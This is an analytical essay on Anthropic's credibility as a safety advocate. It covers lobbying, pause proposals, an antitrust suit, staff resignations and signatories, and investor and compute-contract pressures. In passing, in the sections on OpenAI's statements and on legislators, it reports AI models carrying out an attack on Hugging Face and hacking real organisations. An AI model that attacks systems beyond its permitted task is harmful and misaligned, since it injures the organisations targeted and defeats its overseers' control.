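### Lobbying and political spending

Anthropic's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $720,000 in 2024 to about $3.1 million in 2025. OpenAI's rose from $1.76 million to about $3 million, and Meta spent about $26 million in 2025. Anthropic made its largest political gift in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amodei promised in June that Anthropic would put substantial money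 behind its proposals on testing and job losses.

These sums are weak evidence of motives, and $20 million was a small sacrifice for a company that investors valued at $380 billion that month. The choice of recipient is slightly better evidence, because Anthropic was funding candidates whose views on regulation the White House opposed while it was also in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### The charge of regulatory capture

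In August 2026 David Sacks, who had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles issues driving licences in many American states and is notorious for its queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That answers the claim that licensing would ruin the industry, but not that it would favour Anthropic. A new agency would have few staff who understood frontier models, so it might have to learn from the companies it regulated, especially the market leader, which would have the most expertise to share.

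Amodei replied, in a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemption in SB 53 and proposals for stricter testing of frontier models. The evidence mostly supports him on the design of these rules, but he overstates how completely SB 53 spares small companies. Any developer that trains a model above the law's computing threshold still has some reporting duties, whatever its revenue. A start-up that hopes to grow past the revenue threshold also has to prepare beforehand.

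Critics found better evidence in a draft of federal legislation that leaked from Anthropic. It contained a broad pre-emption clause, which would let federal law override state laws. A leader could use such a clause to replace several strict state laws with one mild national one. In a December post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei conceded that the clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill. He said the company now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, a claim that readers can soon check against the bills it supports.

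Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a separate reason for suspicion. They cannot recall a model after releasing it, so a rule that lets the government reverse a release would be harder for them to obey. Such a rule can help Anthropic against these competitors even if it exempts every small company. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models in July. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned that such models could be misused but said the company had never advocated a ban.

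Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks nobody should trust the company winning the race to set its pace. This objection is persuasive against the antitrust waiver, because Amodei wrote that governments need only permit the talks, not take part in them. It is much less persuasive against the legislation Amodei proposed in November, which would leave the decision to elected officials.

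### A promise that depends on everyone else

Many critics think a company gives up nothing by making a conditional call for restraint. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers saw the June post as a way to create excitement before the listing, and points out that Anthropic had dropped its own pause pledge four months earlier. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the older accusation of "doom marketing", in which a company advertises a product by calling it dangerously good.

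The conditions were also unlikely to be met. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control, and Anthropic itself noted that companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos. If a worldwide pause would cost Anthropic $20 billion and the company saw a 1% chance that everyone would agree to it, the expected cost of its offer would be $200 million, far less than the $93.5 billion it raised by selling shares five months later. This estimate also assumes that Anthropic would have paused, though it wrote only that it expected to.

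However, a statement that is easy to make can still be useful. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. If that is right, a promise to stop if others do is worthless without enforcement, because a company would gain by breaking it after the others had stopped. But if the danger is great enough, each company may prefer to hold back as long as its rivals do, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each then needs only to be convinced that the others will hold back, and public statements can help with that. Anthropic's own account is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. It warned that whoever kept going could inherit the lead, which is why it insisted on verification.

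The offer to admit evaluators is a better answer to the critics, because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the access is permanent, so evaluators could expose a broken promise long after the publicity faded. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to match the offer. Three days before Amodei's essay, though, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Evaluators inside the company can learn more than an institute that tests a finished model. But Anthropic admitted them by choice, and turning away a government body at almost the same time weakened its case for outside scrutiny.

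### The complaint that Anthropic asks for too little

Many safety researchers believe the warnings and therefore think the requests are too weak. One commenter on the June post was struck that Anthropic admitted it did not know how to solve alignment, yet continued because less cautious companies might otherwise win. Another suggested that, for a large enough payment, Anthropic could give outsiders the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years. Neither antitrust law nor international politics prevents a company from offering this on its own.

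The July statement divided the same community. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that some felt vindicated while others thought the signatories were still toning down their message. The statement's vagueness helped it attract many signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because a plan is better than panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Governments would have learned much more about what the signatories wanted from a call for every company to stop for six months, but far fewer people would have signed it.

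Amodei's position on pausing has not become steadily stronger either. In June his company said the world should have the option of a temporary pause. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, and that the industry should slow down instead. The two statements are compatible if the option is only for emergencies, but a government could reasonably wonder which to prepare for. Mowshowitz is frustrated that Amodei keeps opening his essays with AI's great potential, and says Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make AI turn out well.

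Amodei answers that Anthropic has tried to get the strictest rules that were politically achievable. In the December post he says that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates have criticized this pragmatism. SB 53 passed after SB 1047 was vetoed, which supports his claim. But a powerful company also affects what is achievable. Anthropic's lukewarm letter on SB 1047 gave the governor less reason to sign the bill than firm support would have, though nobody can show that a stronger letter would have prevented the veto.

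### Why a leader's warning might deserve more weight

A leading developer has information that outsiders lack. Only Anthropic could report that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, or that the speedup its models achieved on a standard exercise in optimizing AI training code had risen from threefold to 52-fold in about a year. These figures are more useful than general statements of concern because evaluators with access to the company can check them. Anthropic also admitted that lines of code exaggerate productivity, which a company interested only in hype might have left out.

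*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of people who signed the July statement. Of the first 1,134, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta, so more than half had no stake in Anthropic's lead. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that agreement among such bitter rivals is a warning people should heed. The signatories asked for tools that could slow their own work, which would be a strange way to protect established companies from newcomers, though they do share an interest in doing so.

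Amodei's own argument undermines some defenders' further claim that a leader's call for a slowdown must be sincere because the leader has the most to lose. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. If he is right, Anthropic would give up some growth but keep its position, so the call is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if Anthropic stood to lose more. Investors do not seem to have expected much harm either. Parekh notes that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait, although other news may have contributed.

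Political retaliation is a more plausible risk. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its safety advocacy could provoke it. If a company speaks out even though it expects a government to punish it, that choice is better evidence of its motives. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Fortune (2026) described the company's relations with the government in July as an uneasy truce. But that dispute was about how customers use Claude, not the pace of AI development. Export controls also forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that summer. OpenAI had to delay a model over similar capabilities, so the suspension is poor evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views.

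### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but condemn some automatically, whatever the justification. A deal between competitors to limit what they produce is a standard example, and a joint pause in developing and releasing models looks very much like such a deal.

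The risk depends on the design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

| How companies would pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
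| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| All sign an agreement to pause together | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |

For a pause to work, companies would need to notify one another, check compliance and penalise cheating, but terms like these are also the best proof of an unlawful agreement. Arguing that the pause protects the public might not help. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had not bought anything from the companies, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court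 testing this.

On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accuse the four companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's support as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption from antitrust law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that by asking for an exemption, the companies showed they understood the legal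 risk.

The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. If slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less, each subscriber would lose $12 a year, and the companies would owe each one $36 after tripling. For ten million subscribers, the total would be $360 million.

Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow their products. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and public statements by several executives that slowing down would be wise are not enough by themselves. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition, so the July statement is legally safer than a private understanding about release dates would be. Stan points out that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns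 are fake, so the plaintiffs could win even if Amodei is sincere.

Opponents of the waiver doubt that safety work needs it. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an effort to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, companies need a waiver mainly to agree on pace, which is also the kind of agreement most likely to benefit them commercially.

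Congress could solve much of the problem by requiring developers to stop at defined levels of danger, since companies obeying a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but thinks it unlikely soon. Regulators could also publish guidance, and Lawfare describes a possible exemption modelled on the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Europe would need its own solution, because Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that its later guidance on agreements between competitors protects sustainability standards but not AI safety. Amodei's turn towards legislation in November therefore made his request easier to defend in court and less open to the charge that companies would be regulating themselves.

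### How people received OpenAI's similar statements

OpenAI met the same suspicion when it was the clear leader. In May 2023, six months after it released ChatGPT, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and critics accused him of trying to shut out smaller developers. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Any market leader that asks for licensing seems to be accused of seeking regulatory capture, whatever its reputation for safety, but OpenAI made the accusation more believable by later opposing much of what it had asked for.

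On 2 June 2026, two days before Anthropic's post about a pause, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes its "reverse federalism", which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. In late July Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' statement.

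Axios reported that the Hugging Face breach had rattled "even" Altman, treating his concern as striking because he had been a leading advocate of faster development. This fits the finding that listeners take more notice of a speaker who departs from the position they expect. But Altman also had an obvious motive for speaking, since OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack and the company would benefit if people saw the danger as a problem for the whole industry. Amodei said every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, which was generous to a rival and also supported his case for industry-wide rules.

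By September, most critics treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. The subscribers sued both, and the administration's remark about moats applied to both. But Karpf singled out Amodei because Anthropic was ahead and preparing to list its shares. OpenAI's support made Anthropic's proposal look less like an attack on a competitor, but it gave people who suspected a cartel more reason to worry.

### Can credibility be measured?

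Polls show low trust in AI companies as a group. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Surveys by Gallup and Bentley University found that the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. These questions did not name a company, so the answers cannot show whether people believe Anthropic more than its rivals or whether its success changed their minds.

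Anyone polling the public about Anthropic would have to account for the company's growing fame. Suppose 10% of people trusted it at first, 5% distrusted it and 85% had no opinion, and a few years later those figures were 30%, 30% and 40%. The share who trusted it would have tripled, but its net rating (trust minus distrust) would have fallen from 5 points to zero. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people repeatedly about several named companies, and by asking separately whether they believe a company's warnings and whether they trust it to regulate itself.

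Laws are a more practical test, and Anthropic's record on them is mixed. It supported transparency laws that passed in California, New York and Illinois, and opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected 99 to 1. None of the state laws requires developers to slow down. Amodei says that a White House accord has since called for steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. But legislators had their own reasons and heard from many others, so their votes are weak evidence that they believed Anthropic. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the July statement, his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) cited the employees' warnings and recent cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked real organisations.

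Rivals' endorsements may be weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than they look. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier, and Musk posted "Dario is right", both within about a day of the September essay. But neither had publicly joined Anthropic when it raised the idea of a pause in June. The Hugging Face breach happened in between, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He seems to have trusted what his own models did more than what a competitor said, much as governments acted on evidence about the ozone layer without having to trust DuPont. The evidence would be stronger if rivals copied a demanding commitment without such a shock. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators could become an example, if its evaluators get the same access as Anthropic's and can publish what they find.

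## Staff, shareholders and spending: pressures inside the company

Anthropic's leaders could hold the same beliefs they held in 2021 and still run a less cautious company. Growth has changed who works there and how much money they would lose if a model came out late. It has also brought large bills and shareholders who invested expecting rapid growth. All of this can affect a decision to hold back a model, even if nobody involved has changed their mind about the danger.

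### Who joins

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 employees. If 80 of the first 100 joined mainly because of safety, and one in five of the next 4,900 did, the number of such people would have risen from 80 to 1,060 while their share of the staff fell from 80% to 21%. The company could then truthfully say that more people than ever had joined it for safety, even though early employees would be right that this group had become a minority.

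The proportions are unknown, but some insiders describe a change of this kind. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Five accounts are too few to show how common the problem is, and a spokesperson would be unlikely to confirm it.

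The change in staff probably matters least for the biggest decisions, because all seven founders are still at the company and control most of the votes. It matters more for small ones, such as whether an engineer reports an odd test result or a team spends another week checking it. The founders depend on those small decisions, since they can only weigh a danger if somebody tells them about it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

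Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He announced it on X, where his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

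Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI systems with these hazards.

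Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, because he gave up money to leave. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He would have reached six months in about early November, shortly before the company listed. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to damage its main rival, but he accused both companies of the same thing.

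Coxon's account is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His description of the mood inside the company is more informative. He sometimes noticed what seemed to him excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Exaggerated distrust of a rival can lead a careful firm to launch something dangerous that it would otherwise have held back, as in the earlier example of the incumbent and its challenger.

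Anthropic's leaders mostly agreed with Coxon. Dario Amodei said he agreed with him "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct, though an employee with a stake in the company's success had little to gain by saying so. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

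Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Both predate Coxon's posts, and a plan to give outsiders permanent access probably took more than four days to work out. The resignation may have hastened the announcement without changing its content.

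paddo concludes from Amodei's reply that he and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts. They did disagree about one, which is whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it. Hubinger and Coxon both think AI might kill everyone. Someone who expects a less careful replacement to take over their work has a reason to stay, and someone who doubts this has a reason to go. Resignations therefore remove people who have lost faith in Anthropic's strategy, however worried the remaining staff may be. After enough of them, the company could be full of people who fear extinction and contain hardly anyone who would vote to stop.

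### The employees who signed

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The list of signatories that akrolsmir copied on launch day includes their employers.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
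| Others | 18 | 2% |

Anthropic's 533 signatories equalled about a tenth of its November workforce, and probably a larger share of its staff in July, when the company was smaller. They included recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, so concern about the pace of AI had spread beyond the safety teams. This is some evidence against the idea that newer employees care only about the business. Google and Meta employ far more people, most of whom don't work on frontier models, so their low numbers of signatories are weak evidence of what their AI researchers think.

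Signing did not take much courage, since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement and at least five of Anthropic's founders signed it. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity, while others may have worried about how their employers would react, especially at companies that had not endorsed the statement.

The signatures and the resignation both come from people who chose to speak. Such testimony can establish that something exists, as when one honest witness proves that a team skipped a safety test, although Coxon reported nothing of the kind. The signatures show that at least 533 employees were willing to ask for a way to slow down, but not what the other nine-tenths think or how many signatories would want Anthropic to slow down alone. A confidential survey of the whole staff could find out, especially if it was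 repeated every year with the same questions and included people who had recently left. The evaluators who now have access to the company would be well placed to run one.

### What the staff own

Employees' shares were worth an estimated $232 billion around the time of the listing. That figure may include some of the seven founders' stakes, which were worth roughly $160 billion at the first day's closing price. Subtracting the full $160 billion leaves $72 billion, or about $14 million for each of 5,000 employees. Individual holdings vary hugely, because people who joined early received their shares when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value.

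A researcher with $14 million in stock might find a worrying result and think the company should hold back its next model. If she expects the delay to lower the share price by 5%, she stands to lose $700,000 by persuading her colleagues, and they would lose money too. She may well speak up anyway, but everyone in the discussion has the same financial reason to find the result less worrying than it looks. The founders may also need the employees' support in any dispute with the trust.

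Wealth can also make people more independent. Once the researcher has sold most of her shares, the price hardly affects her, and she can afford to resign. Anthropic's listing made it easier for staff to gain that independence. Shares they do not yet own have the opposite effect, because anyone who leaves forfeits them. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their stock. The financial pressure to stay quiet may therefore be strongest on recent recruits, who have the most shares still to receive and the least saved.

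### Promises to give the money away

The listing raised Dario Amodei's fortune from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion, by Forbes' estimates. Huamani reports that Amodei and the other founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though the commitment is voluntary. Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and has promised at least 5% of its own stock to a public benefit fund.

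If Amodei keeps his promise, he will give away about $18.2 billion and keep $4.5 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost him $450 million instead of $2.3 billion. He will be very rich either way and neither loss is likely to matter much to him, so the pledge makes greed a less plausible explanation of his decisions.

But it does not remove the reason to want a high share price. The same 10% fall would cost the charities $1.8 billion. A founder who cares about malaria or AI safety research might find that loss harder to accept than his own, and might feel entitled to take a risk on the charities' behalf that he would never take for himself. Generosity could also lead founders to trust their own motives too much, as the experiments on moral licensing suggest.

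The public benefit fund has a similar problem. When Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion, 5% of its stock was worth about $87 billion; at $1 trillion, it would be worth $50 billion. Organisations that hope for grants from the fund, including some that might otherwise have criticised Anthropic, would have reason to welcome the company's growth. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei listed the contribution among the costly things Anthropic had done for safety. It was costly, but giving away stock does not make any model safer, and it gives more people an interest in the sale of future models.

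Founders could solve much of this by donating early to charities that sell the shares straight away. A charity waiting for a founder to keep a promise has a stake in what Anthropic does next, and that stake ends once the charity receives the shares and sells them. The founders would lose little power by donating early, because most of their votes come from the Class F share. They could apparently give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and still control the general vote.

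### What the company has promised to pay

Anthropic's finances improved quickly in 2026. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and the business generated about $3.45 billion more cash than it used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Each dollar the company spent on compute brought in less than 70 cents of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

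Anthropic has used this success to order much more compute. Estimates of its commitments vary with what they include. Tully counted $630 billion in seven infrastructure contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz estimated the commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion. The amended filing in November listed total purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

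The near-term payments matter more than the total. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, or $17.7 billion a quarter, which is slightly more than the company's third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes puts the payments due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. If that includes the first year, payments after that year will average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic has to keep growing fast to cover contracts it has already signed, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

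Fixed payments like these make delay more expensive. Suppose a new model would add $4 billion a quarter to Anthropic's sales, and serving those extra sales would take $2 billion of compute, roughly the ratio in the second quarter. Suppose also that if the company delayed the model by three months, it would permanently lose three months of the extra sales but no existing customers.

| | Compute bought as needed | Compute under fixed contracts |
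|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Compute costs avoided | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Cost of the delay | $2 billion | $4 billion |

If managers think three more months of testing are worth $3 billion, they will delay the model in the first case and release it in the second. Their values and their opinion of the danger are the same in both cases. The only difference is a contract that someone else may have negotiated a year earlier, when nobody was thinking about this model.

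The true cost could be higher or lower. If customers who account for 5% of existing sales left for a competitor for a year because of the wait, Anthropic would lose another $3.4 billion. But the idle compute would still be useful. The company could use it instead of buying extra capacity at short notice and high prices, as it did in the third quarter, or let its researchers use it for safety work. If this saved $1 billion, the delay in the table would cost $3 billion instead of $4 billion.

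Anthropic can afford such a delay. Counting available credit and the roughly $117 billion that Zinner says it will keep from the share sale, it has about $250 billion to draw on. That would cover the contracts for around two and a half years even if the company sold nothing, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Nobody at Anthropic can honestly say that the bills force it to release a model next month, though the company might not be able to afford a pause of several years.

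In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin cited $500 billion of compute deals among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that such deals were ordinary business and predated his call to pace the frontier. Amodei is right on both points, but each such contract makes the kind of delay he now recommends more expensive. A company that expected to slow down could ask its suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries during a safety delay. It would presumably have to pay more for such terms, and agreeing to do so would be a convincing sign that it meant to use them.

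### What investors expect

Anthropic told the people who bought its shares about its mission. On the cover of its prospectus, it describes its balancing duty as a public benefit corporation. Investors can learn from this that the company may give up some profit, but not how much. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

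In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Google is a discouraging precedent. It put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, and critics later accused the company of abandoning them. Anthropic's purpose is at least part of its charter, although shareholders would find it very hard to enforce.

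Selling shares to the public also affects what a company can safely say. Anthropic devoted 69,800 words of its prospectus to risks, about 30% of the document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the harms appear there only as possible costs to the company. One of the risks Anthropic lists is that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Its lawyers now have a reason to tone down the warnings it is known for. But investors could also sue if the company conceals a serious risk, and Anthropic admitted in a securities filing that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. Becoming a public company may therefore make Anthropic more open about facts that affect its business and more guarded about everything else.

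The share price puts a different pressure on managers. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors will pay that much only for a company they expect to grow enormously. If a three-month delay made them slightly less optimistic and the price fell 1%, they would lose $17.5 billion on paper, more than four times the lost sales in the example above. Investors could not vote the founders out, but a lower price would make it harder for the company to raise money and reduce the staff's wealth.

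Some of the new shareholders have another reason to want Anthropic to move quickly. Seven companies bought stock privately alongside the public offering, and Zinner found that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, one of the five, also offers financing to help Anthropic pay the rent on its equipment. If Anthropic slowed down for long, these companies could lose orders as well as money on their shares, though they have no ordinary votes to use against a slowdown.

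There is hardly any evidence yet on how the share price responds to safety decisions. The shares rose 8% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, which suggests that investors did not strongly object to it. But the shares had fallen by about 8.5% on their second day on the market, so a move of that size is not unusual for this stock. Researchers would need to compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies after many unexpected delays and releases, but the company has been listed for less than three weeks.

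### Size, leadership and the case of OpenAI

OpenAI has also lost prominent people over safety, among them Jan Leike, who resigned in 2024 and now works for Anthropic. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts had 28 times as many views as Leike's announcement, though that may only mean that many more people were worried about AI by 2026. More importantly, Leike moved to a rival that he presumably thought more careful, so the industry kept his expertise, whereas Coxon left the industry altogether. If people who give up on Anthropic see no better developer to join, their departures will do more damage than those from OpenAI did.

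OpenAI had only 770 staff in 2023 when their threat to leave brought back Sam Altman, which shows that employees' financial interests can matter even at a small company. Its staff still have a great deal at stake, but OpenAI has put off its own listing, so they have fewer opportunities to sell their shares than Anthropic's employees do.

Few of the pressures in this section depend on being first. Hiring thousands of people dilutes a company's culture whatever its rank, and every developer near the frontier needs long contracts for compute. Coxon made the same accusation against both companies, although their market positions had been changing all year. Leadership adds a high share price that depends partly on staying ahead, and a belief that the mission requires it. After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place".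 According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better. Amodei still argues that a race to the top works best when the company is in the lead.

If Anthropic lost its lead, it would still have the same 5,000 employees and the same contracts, but less revenue to pay for them. It might then have more reason to rush its next model than it ever had while it was ahead.
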